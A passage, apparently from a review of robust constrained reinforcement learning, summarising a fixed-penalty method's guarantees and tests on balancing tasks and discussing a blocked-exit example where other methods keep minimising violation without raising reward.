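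Ganguly and colleagues prove that, with their fixed penalty, both the reward shortfall and the clipped violation per episode tend to zero if the environment is smooth and learnable enough. The violation bound covers the adversaries used in training, which attack reward and cost together, so it doesn't directly cover one that attacks cost alone. In tests on two simple balancing tasks with an adversary that disturbed the motion, the method stayed within its cost limit, while a version with no constraint exceeded it. They didn't compare the method with an adaptive multiplier.

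None of these methods solves the problem of the blocked exit. If the adversary can choose the blocked exit, the worst-case violation never falls below 7. The methods of Ma and colleagues and of Satheesh and colleagues would then keep updating the policy to reduce that violation, and never to increase reward.
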